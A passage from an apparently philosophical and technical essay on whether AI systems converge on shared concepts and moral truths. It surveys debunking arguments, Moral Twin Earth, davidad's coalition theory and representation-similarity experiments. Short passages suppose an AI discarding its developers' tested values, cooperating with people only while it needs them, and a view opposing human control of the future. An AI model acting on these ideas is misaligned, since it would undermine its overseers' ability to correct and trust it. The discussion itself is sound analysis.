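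Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Others have made similar arguments against the desire for retribution and the tendency to favour our own species.

Debunkers doubt that evolution gave people true moral beliefs, and this doubt applies at least as strongly to an AI. Training rewards an AI for predicting what people write and for earning their approval. The AI would earn the same rewards even if everyone were wrong about whether doctors may lie. It would therefore inherit moral judgements that may never have tracked the truth, and its training wouldn't check whether they were true. The critic of orthogonality replies that evolution also gave people general powers of reasoning, which let them work out moral truths. But that reasoning has to start from some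 moral judgements, and debunkers argue that evolution shaped those too.

Street herself gives up the independence of moral facts and holds that they are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's moral attitudes. Debunking has little force against facts of this kind. As Dale and Saad point out, nobody thinks that evolution could show us to be wrong about etiquette, because our attitudes determine what good etiquette is. But on this view, creatures with a different evolutionary history would have different moral facts, so an accurate mind elsewhere in the universe would not need ours. Even so, learning why a belief evolved could be evidence against it, for example if people who reflected would abandon the belief that wasting food is always wrong once they learned its origin.

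Dale and Saad also worry about how an AI will respond to these arguments. If it first meets them after release, it may abandon values that its developers had carefully tested. Training a highly capable AI to ignore them probably won't work, and training it to accept them all would quickly change its values. If it learns to accept only some, it may apply the lesson too widely. For example, an AI that learned to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts might also reject the special importance of friends and family. The arguments could change an AI's values even if they are unsound. Whether they are sound is very controversial, and some philosophers think they would undermine many beliefs outside morality too.

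### Cooperation and Moral Twin Earth

A mind that studied many societies, unlike one that studied only stars, would probably find concepts such as "promise", "fair share" and "cheat" useful, because creatures that depend on one another face similar problems. These concepts could also affect what an AI does, since an AI that gains from working with people has a reason to keep its promises to them, but only while it needs their cooperation.

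In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three routes from intelligence to good behaviour: this one, a lasting benevolent disposition, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

Some realists identify goodness with a natural pattern that science could study. David Brink suggests that good things are those that help human beings survive and flourish. Richard Boyd compares "good" to "water". People referred to H2O as "water" long before they knew chemistry, because H2O shaped their use of the word. Boyd thinks that "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of the word, and that we can gradually learn what that property is. If he is right, an AI could investigate goodness much as a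 chemist investigates water.

The best-known objection is Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth. Their article *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996) presents a close variant with Martians. In it, humans who reflected perfectly would all come to judge actions by their consequences. Martians have similar institutions and also use moral words to praise, blame and decide what to do, but perfect reflection would lead them to a theory based on duties. In the patient's case, the human theory might require the doctor to lie, and the Martian theory might forbid it.

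If "right" refers to the property that regulates its use, the human word and the Martian word refer to different properties. The human who says that lying to the patient is right and the Martian who says it is wrong are both correct and do not disagree, any more than people from different countries disagree when one says "the president is a crook" and the other says "the president is honest." Horgan and Timmons find this absurd, because if the two species met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about who was right. A theory on which they could not disagree must be wrong about what those words mean.

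Horgan and Timmons think that humans probably differ in the same way. They cite Hilary Putnam's account of his disagreement with a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought all government welfare spending was wrong, including spending on public schools. Both were sophisticated philosophers who knew the relevant facts and had thought through their positions. Horgan and Timmons find it very unlikely that making either man's views more coherent would have led them to agree.

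Väyrynen (2018) defends Boyd's theory in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, arguing that the objection never applied to it because Boyd also puts a condition on reference that concerns knowledge. Under this condition, a word refers to a property only if something tends to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.

### Reference magnetism

Another response is that some properties are easier to refer to than others, so a word can refer to one of them even when people's usage fits something else better. This idea, called reference magnetism, comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Before modern chemistry, people sometimes called other yellow metals "gold". Their usage fitted the element less well than it fitted an odd category covering every sample they had called gold. Yet we take them to have meant the element and to have made some mistakes, because the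 element, unlike the odd category, is a real division in nature.

*The Methodological Implications of Reference Magnetism on Moral Twin Earth* (Mokriski, 2020) describes how several theorists have applied this idea to morality. If there is a moral "joint in nature", human and Martian moral words could both refer to it, even though the two communities use them differently. The communities would then disagree about the doctor's lie, as common sense suggests, and at least one would be wrong.

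Magnetism resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but supports the argument about AI much less, because it concerns what a word refers to, not what its users know. The Martians' "right" could refer to rightness even if they remained wrong about it forever. Likewise, an AI's "good" could refer to goodness even if most of its beliefs about goodness were false.

Matti Eklund objects in *Choosing Normative Concepts* that magnetism may address the wrong question. One property could be more fundamental than another but matter less when we decide what to do. Physicists regard electric charge as fundamental, for instance, but nobody thinks we should therefore base our decisions on it.

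Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, tries to explain why "wrong" has a stable meaning without relying on this kind of naturalness. He starts from a theory on which the correct interpretation of people's thoughts is the one that makes them most reasonable, then adds assumptions about what is actually wrong. Because the result depends on those moral assumptions, an AI couldn't use it to discover what is wrong without already having some moral views.

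### Two kinds of ought

Eklund also raises a problem that would remain even if there are independent moral facts, restated in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2026). Another community might have a concept, "ought*", that guides their actions exactly as "ought" guides ours but picks out different actions. Perhaps the doctor ought to tell the truth but ought* to lie. Both communities could know all the facts about what people ought and ought* to do. Neither would be mistaken about anything, but they would still act differently.

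We might say that the doctor obviously ought to do what he ought to do. The others can reply that he ought* to do what he ought* to do. If we offer reasons for preferring our concept, they can offer reasons* for preferring theirs. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he takes from Tristram McPherson.

The symmetry is a problem only for those Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality itself favours some actions over others. They need to explain what makes "ought" special. If they say that it is the concept we ought to use, the other community can equally say that "ought*" is the concept they ought* to use. If they point to some descriptive feature, such as being simpler, we can accept that "ought" has this feature and still wonder what to do.

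Ardent realists could instead deny that "ought*" is possible, because a concept's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Eklund thinks this is their only potentially defensible option, but that it faces serious difficulties. Even if it succeeded, a more alien community might guide its actions by concepts with quite different roles, and we would again have to ask which concepts to use. McPherson (2018) argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that this option does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund without it.

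Eklund suspects there may be no further fact about which concept to use. He also describes a view on which the remaining question, what to do, calls for a decision rather than a belief. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) applies this idea to a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both communities' moral facts but still has to choose which set of facts to consult. It adds that, in practice, having the twin community's moral knowledge would be about as bad for us as having false moral beliefs.

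An advanced AI could easily be in the visitor's position, since it could learn both concepts from the two communities' books. If its training had attached its goals to "ought*", it would not have made a mistake, so no further evidence would reveal one. Eklund notes that the problem might not be significant if the concepts differed only in rare and unimportant cases. Two communities that disagreed only about kind lies could probably accept either community's AI, but they could not if they disagreed about whether human beings may live.

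### The largest coalition of minds

In his dialogue with Vals, davidad proposes a theory on which intelligent minds would share a concept of good and have a reason to act on it. He holds that ethics is what the largest coalition of minds, including minds in other universes, would settle on.

The theory assumes that every logically consistent universe exists. Minds in some universes simulate others, and a way of life that many minds choose to simulate gains weight in reality as a whole. Davidad calls this weight "reality-juice". Minds in different universes can't communicate, so each must work out which policy the others will adopt. They look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without consulting one another. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. Minds that want more weight for themselves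 have a reason to adopt the largest coalition's policy, and davidad claims that the ways of life this coalition favours are the ethical ones.

He infers that this policy must be fairly easy to work out, or minds would not converge on it. He also infers that it must benefit everyone involved, because no universe can invade another, and that it must be open to many kinds of mind, because the coalition grows by including them. He concludes that the good is roughly a mutually beneficial flourishing that explores many possible futures and combines what they produce. He does not base it on human values, but he expects that people who reflected for long enough would endorse it. He opposes keeping most of the future under recognisably human control.

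When Vals points out that people disagree about ethics, davidad answers that physicists still disagree about how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics. He also thinks there has been clear moral progress over the same period as scientific progress. But physicists can test their theories against observations, and the coalition sends no observable signals. Even if no coalition existed, people could come to agree more about ethics because they increasingly trade, read and govern themselves in similar ways.

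Vals is also wary of acting on such unusual metaphysics, because reasoning of this kind has no clear record of leading people to good decisions. In reply, davidad says he accepts his views because they explain puzzles such as why anything exists. This reply gives people not already convinced by the explanations little reason to rely on the theory when deciding how to build AI.

Eklund's question also applies to this theory. A mind could know exactly what the largest coalition favours and still ask why it should join, or why it should not join a smaller coalition whose members want what it wants. The answer that joining brings more weight in reality will persuade only a mind that wants such weight. A paperclip maximiser might join if it expected this to produce more paperclips, but its final goal would not have changed. Motivation seems to be a practical concern for davidad too. He criticises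 Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character, because it doesn't directly connect behaving well with Claude's own well-being.

A commenter calls the theory a "promissory note" and asks for several missing details: whether "the largest coalition" has a robust definition, whether what the coalition wants is compatible with human flourishing in the near future, and how reliably current AI development will produce systems that want to join. Part of the answer, for davidad, is that today's language models already understand goodness well enough for further reflection to improve them. This is a claim about particular systems, and his theory of ethics can't establish it.

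## Experiments that compare the representations of different models

davidad believes that today's language models already understand goodness. Whether he is right depends on the particular networks, and so does the more basic question of whether separately trained networks form the same concepts at all. The theorems about shared concepts leave this second question open, but researchers can investigate it by giving the same inputs to several networks and comparing what happens inside them.

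A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding of that input. We can compare networks by how they arrange the inputs, including which ones they place close together. We can't compare the numbers directly, because even two copies of one network will use them differently if they start training from different random settings.

### Counting shared neighbours

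Suppose two medical networks embed the same six conditions. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but imagine that each network gives each condition just one, its position on a line. For each condition, we list its two nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists.

| Condition | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
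| Influenza | 1 | 1 | pneumonia, asthma | pneumonia, asthma | 2 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | 3 | influenza, asthma | influenza, asthma | 2 |
| Asthma | 4 | 6 | pneumonia, influenza | arthritis, pneumonia | 1 |
| Sprain | 10 | 20 | fracture, arthritis | fracture, arthritis | 2 |
| Fracture | 11 | 21 | sprain, arthritis | sprain, arthritis | 2 |
| Arthritis | 13 | 8 | fracture, sprain | asthma, pneumonia | 0 |

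The networks share 9 of a possible 12 neighbours, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.75. They disagree mainly about arthritis. Network A puts it with the injuries, perhaps because all three affect bones and joints, while B puts it near asthma, perhaps because both last for years. For n items and k neighbours, the formula is:

score = (1/n) × Σ over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in network A. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average. This chance level is 0.4 here, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the chance level would be just under 0.01.

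This score does not measure distances. If B placed the sprain and the fracture ten times as far along the line, every condition would keep the same neighbours. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items, so their scores would change.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the result with a small trained adapter, and feed it into the later layers of the other. If the combined network still performs the task, the two representations are compatible.

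### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough network trained on either will learn a model of that world.

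In one test, researchers compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and data. They grouped the models by their performance on a varied set of visual tasks and measured how similar the representations were within each group. Representations were similar among the most competent models but differed among the weak ones.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models embedded the pictures, the language models embedded the captions, and the researchers counted how many neighbours each picture shared with its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched a leading vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

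The highest scores in this comparison were about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that two networks shared on average fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above chance, even though the networks have no type of input in common, but far below what they would score if they represented reality in the same way. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

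"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. (Critics of Hoffman's theorem made a similar point about organisms with several goals.) Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason fits the results for CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with their captions. Its representations matched those of language models particularly well, but the match weakened after further training on the narrower task of classifying images.

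They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. It relies on a quantity called pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose doctors appear in one scene in 50 and stethoscopes in one in 100. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one scene in 5,000. If they actually appear together in one in 200, which is 25 times as often, their PMI is log 25, or about 3.2. If every photograph and every description captured everything in its scene, the PMI would be the same for pictures and text. Networks that learned these numbers perfectly would represent the relationship between doctors and stethoscopes in the same way.

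Real observations capture only some of an object's properties. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour, which may limit how similar representations learned from different kinds of observation can become.

### Correcting the measures

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look more alike than they are, partly because of their width, the number of values in each embedding. When embeddings are long and the test items are few, measures such as CKA indicate similarity even between unrelated sets of random numbers.

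Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Comparing a 20-layer network with a 30-layer one gives 600 scores, and the highest of 600 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so the effects of width and depth can both look like convergence.

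Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the data. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they have a threshold, τ, that mismatched data exceed only about 5% of the time. They treat the threshold as zero and rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative

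If the observed score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30, the calibrated score is only about 0.14.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and for another measure of overall geometry it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with video models, although only the larger video models showed a clear trend.

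The networks still show growing overlap in which items are neighbours, but the distances did not match, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They note that it refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, since networks whose whole geometry matched would also share neighbours. They don't know why only the neighbours converge.

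The difference between matching neighbours and matching distances matters for the argument from accurate beliefs to good goals. Two medical systems that represent the same patients as most similar would tend to group patients the same way, but they could still differ on how far a mild infection is from a severe one. A system that has to weigh one harm against another may need more than the grouping.

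### Shared attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes an explanation in which each item has a small number of attributes, and a network's embedding of the item is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. A photograph of a dog might have the attributes "animal", "furry" and "outdoors". Two networks can represent the photograph with the same attributes but different weights. Items that share many attributes will then be neighbours in both networks, although the distances between them may differ.

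To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They applied the method to 30 sets of embeddings from text and image models. The rewritten embeddings usually shared more neighbours than the originals, especially when an image model was compared with a text model. This is what we would expect if the attributes are the part that the models share.

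They also found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones. This fits the usual statistical rule that error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have about ten times the error in its representation. If the same holds for concepts, networks might agree closely about influenza but much less about a disease that few people have described. They might also agree less about unfamiliar moral problems.

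Bangachev and colleagues doubt that PMI explains the agreement, partly because two things may occur together more often in one model's training data than in another's. Their evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas the largest models have more than a trillion.

### Networks that predict the effects of actions

All these networks embed pictures or text, but an agent also needs to predict what its actions will do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems trained to make such predictions develop similar representations. Each system had a fixed vision network and a predictor that learned how actions would change the scene. The vision networks differed between systems, but the predictors shared the same basic design. The systems learned five simulated tasks, including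 navigating a maze and handling a rope.

As the reference, they used the system that planned best overall, whose vision network was a small version of the DINOv2 model. During training, predictors that received input from two other modern vision networks, SigLIP and MAE, came to share more neighbours with the reference. Similarity usually fell when the predictors began to transform their input, then often rose again as they learned, so they did not simply inherit it from the vision networks.

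A system built on ResNet, an older kind of vision network, remained the least similar. This could be because it planned badly in most tasks. But its predictor was also the least similar to the reference in the maze, where it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than systems with the three larger versions of DINOv2 (72 to 74%). Models that perform a task about equally well therefore don't necessarily have similar representations, at least when the task is this narrow.

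Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one system's predictor to the second half of another's. With the first half from the reference system and the second from the SigLIP system, the combined predictor succeeded 90% of the time in the maze and 62% in a harder task involving a wall. With the first half from the MAE system and the second from the reference system, it succeeded 74% of the time in the maze but only 2% in the wall task. Li and colleagues attribute the failure in the wall task mainly to the MAE system's weaker planning there, because an adapter can't supply information that the first half never learned.

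### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts similarly enough, a system should be able to translate between their embeddings without being told which ones correspond, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of a city by the layout of their streets. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called vec2vec that does this.

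The system learns to convert embeddings from each network into a common space and then into the other network's space. It is trained so that translated embeddings are hard to tell apart from real ones, an embedding translated there and back returns close to where it started, and texts that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards. Jha and colleagues gave it each network's embeddings of a million text passages, with no passage in common between the two sets.

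They tested the translations on batches of 8,192 texts, checking whether each text's translated embedding was closer to the correct target than to any other. It was for 82% to 100% of the texts, depending on the pair of networks, compared with about 0.01% by chance. Some pairs were similar enough that their embeddings matched without translation, but for most pairs the untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

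Jha and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict Gröger and colleagues' finding that overall geometry does not converge. The translator can stretch and bend the space, so it can succeed even if the original distances differ. Jha and colleagues also compared text with text, while Gröger and colleagues compared pictures with text.

The results were much worse on hospital records, which differed from the questions and encyclopaedia passages used in training. Some pairs of networks still matched every record correctly, but one pair's score fell from 84% on the original kind of text to 1%. Its translations still pointed in roughly the right direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would be perfect). Hospital records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the correct record and still be closer to another patient's. Such a translation might preserve the general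 subject of a record but lose the details that determine treatment.

### Agreement with people

Networks could also agree with one another but not with people. One way to check is to ask people and models which object in a group is the odd one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early version of Google's Gemini made 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects. The models' judgements corresponded closely to people's and reflected understandable features, such as whether an object had to do with animals.

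Other researchers compare models with human brains. They record brain activity while a person reads or listens, then test how well a model's representations of the same words predict that activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies and concludes that larger and more capable models generally predict brain activity better.

This evidence has a weakness similar to the one Gröger and colleagues found. A larger model supplies more numbers from which to predict the scan, which may improve the match by itself. When one of the reviewed studies compared trained models with untrained models of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another found that training on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, already gave nearly the highest match. Further training made the models better at predicting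 text but didn't improve their match to the brain.

Most of these comparisons use ordinary words, objects and pictures. Models that agree on these can still differ greatly on other inputs, as with the image classifier that labelled an apple as a toaster. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes the classifiers that proved harder to fool. They combine predictions from several layers and several image resolutions, so an attack has to change many predictions at once.

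The robustness of these classifiers is still disputed. Outside researchers examined the method in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), and Fort responded in 2025 with a note alleging implementation errors in recent attacks designed for such classifiers. Whoever is right, we can't use a score averaged over ordinary photographs to predict what happens when someone searches for exceptions.

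People may also lack a concept that a capable system has. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internal activity of AlphaZero, a self-taught game program, for concepts that influenced how it played chess. They kept the concepts that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles afterwards.

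Because only four players took part, practice or luck may explain some of the improvement. Still, the study suggests that a system trained without human data can form useful concepts that experts lack, and that experts can learn at least some of them. This is encouraging for people who hope to understand advanced AI, although the researchers selected only concepts that could be taught. Chess players can also test a new idea by seeing whether it helps them win, but people would have no such test for a new concept of goodness.

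### Shared data and shared mistakes

Similarity between networks could reflect the world, human habits or both, because most of the networks in these experiments learned from material that people produced. Two systems trained on medical texts from 1800 could both mistakenly conclude that bloodletting cures fevers. Even a network trained only on photographs learns from scenes that people thought worth photographing. The networks might also be similar partly because many methods for turning data into embeddings use similar mathematical operations.

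Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. They argue that words and images have similar patterns because people made both, and people's experience of the world has patterns of its own. They give the example of dragons, which the networks represent similarly even though dragons don't exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the corresponding Portuguese words are close to one another, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents.

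They distinguish three easily confused claims: that networks share a structure, that the structure is accurate, and that it captures what is fundamental in reality. The experiments mainly support the first. An example they borrow from John Locke shows how a structure could be accurate without being fundamental. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, the water will feel cold to the warm hand and hot to the cool one. Networks that learned from our descriptions could agree perfectly about what feels hot, even though what feels hot depends partly on us. They add that many philosophers think "good" and "ought" also depend partly on us, or don't describe the world at all.

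A defender of Huh and colleagues could answer that models with more similar representations also perform better, which shared mistakes alone would not explain. This reply is reasonable for concepts that a model needs in order to do the tasks well, such as the shapes of objects. It is weaker for moral concepts, because a model can score well on a test of moral judgement by predicting what the people who wrote the test believed.

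Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise another difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something in a person's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. It might represent "dog" and occasionally be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. We can't tell which from knowing when it becomes active, even if we find the same pattern in a second brain.

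Two systems in the health service might likewise group patients identically, but the groups could represent either who is healthy or whom a doctor would call healthy. Landau and Keren suggest examining how the rest of a system uses a representation, and how the representation contributes to success or failure at a task. We would have some reason to think the grouping represented health if a system used it to predict who would survive. If the system used it only to predict what doctors would write, the grouping would more plausibly represent whom a doctor would call healthy.

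## Experiments that compare a model's internal picture with a known truth

Two networks can represent the world in the same way and both be wrong. To test whether a network's representation is accurate, researchers need a world whose structure they already know, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They train a network to predict what happens in that world, then check whether it represents that structure internally.

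### A network that encodes an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player has to know where every disc is and what colour it is now.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave it no board and no rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The first version chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games, since a version retrained without all the games that began with one particular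 opening move, out of the four possible, still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, which is a small second network. The probe takes the first network's internal activity as input and classifies each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when given activity from an untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

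A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used the encoded board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. If the network relied on the encoded board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mistakes in its predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on positions that no real game could reach, which is strong evidence that the network used the board to choose its moves.

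Simple probes that could only take weighted sums of the network's activity had failed to read the board accurately when discs were labelled black or white, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that such probes could read the board when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. The network represented the board correctly, but in different concepts from the ones researchers first looked for.

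### Good directions from a bad map

A model's legal moves in a game are weaker evidence of an accurate world model than they seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and chooses columns at random will still suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

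Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a richer world, the streets of Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated directions such as "north, east, north". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly varied the street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third on random wandering.

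All three networks gave valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity at least 91% of the time.

The researchers then devised two stricter tests. The compression test considers two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same destination. The same continuations are open to both taxis, so the test checks whether the network allows the same continuations for both. The distinction test compares taxis in different situations, where some continuations are open to only one of them, and measures how many of those continuations the network correctly identifies.

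They also introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there.

| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of detour | Valid routes, 50% chance of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
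| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid to 69%. The network could handle the trips it was trained on but was unreliable after a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by directions from the network trained on random routes. Their program used real streets wherever possible, but it still had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors don't explain the network's map. The network still performed well with detours. An incoherent map can be adequate for a task if its faults rarely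 affect the decisions involved.

The network trained on random routes had also seen the most data, 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million for the one trained on shortest routes. But the network trained on varied street lengths, which was just as large and had seen 31 million routes, did no better than the smallest network. This suggests that the variety of routes mattered more than their number or the size of the network. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board. A medical system might have a similar weakness if its training records mostly described patients whose doctors had chosen sensible treatments.

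The same study tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave it enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases. The highest-scoring model did so in 53%. All eight models are now several generations old.

### Orbits without Newton's law

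In the early 1600s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects, tides and much else:

F ∝ m1 × m2 / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m1 and m2 are their masses, and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned this law.

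They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, each giving the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, with 1 being perfect.)

The researchers then trained the network further on a new task, predicting gravitational force for the planets of our own solar system. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points and asked it to supply the rest, but its answers were poor. A simple statistical method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples, so the examples contained enough information to solve the task.

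In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Applied to the network's predicted forces in five samples, the program produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which does not include distance. Applied to the predictions of the method that was given the true state, it produced Newton's law every time.

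The network may have learned five laws of its own, or its answers may have followed no simple pattern, since the program will find some formula for any set of numbers. Either way, the network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable concept of gravitational force.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves. A network that learned new tasks in terms of the board would tend to give the same label to sequences that led to the same position, and often different labels to sequences that led to different positions. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second (1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative). The same network without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

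The trained network tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained another Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so it had recovered as much of the board as its original task required.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. Their probe showed that information about the board was present and in use, while the later test measured whether the network relies on that information when learning something new. Previous training clearly helped with some new tasks. For example, it raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues also cite work by jylin04 and colleagues, who found that an Othello network calculated the board using many separate rules of thumb. A probe could read the board from such a network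 even if the network never applied the rules of the game in any general form.

Finally, they tried a small version of the force test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, a model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, described only as "outcomes", and had to predict the remaining values. Most results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so they probably had the concept but didn't recognise where to apply it.

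### Why the orbit network missed the law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each one its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn from examples which places were close together.

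The original network never learned to represent planets' positions accurately. Liu and colleagues found that the best simple readout of a planet's position had an R² of only 0.86, and that points on a circular orbit had become four blurred clusters inside the network. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

In experiments with simple waves, the unexplained part of the variation, 1 − R², grew in proportion to V^1.33 and shrank in inverse proportion to D^1.15, where V is the number of symbols and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of symbols therefore required more than twice as much data to keep the same accuracy. Extra data helped less at larger scales, and using more than eight numbers to represent each symbol made little difference.

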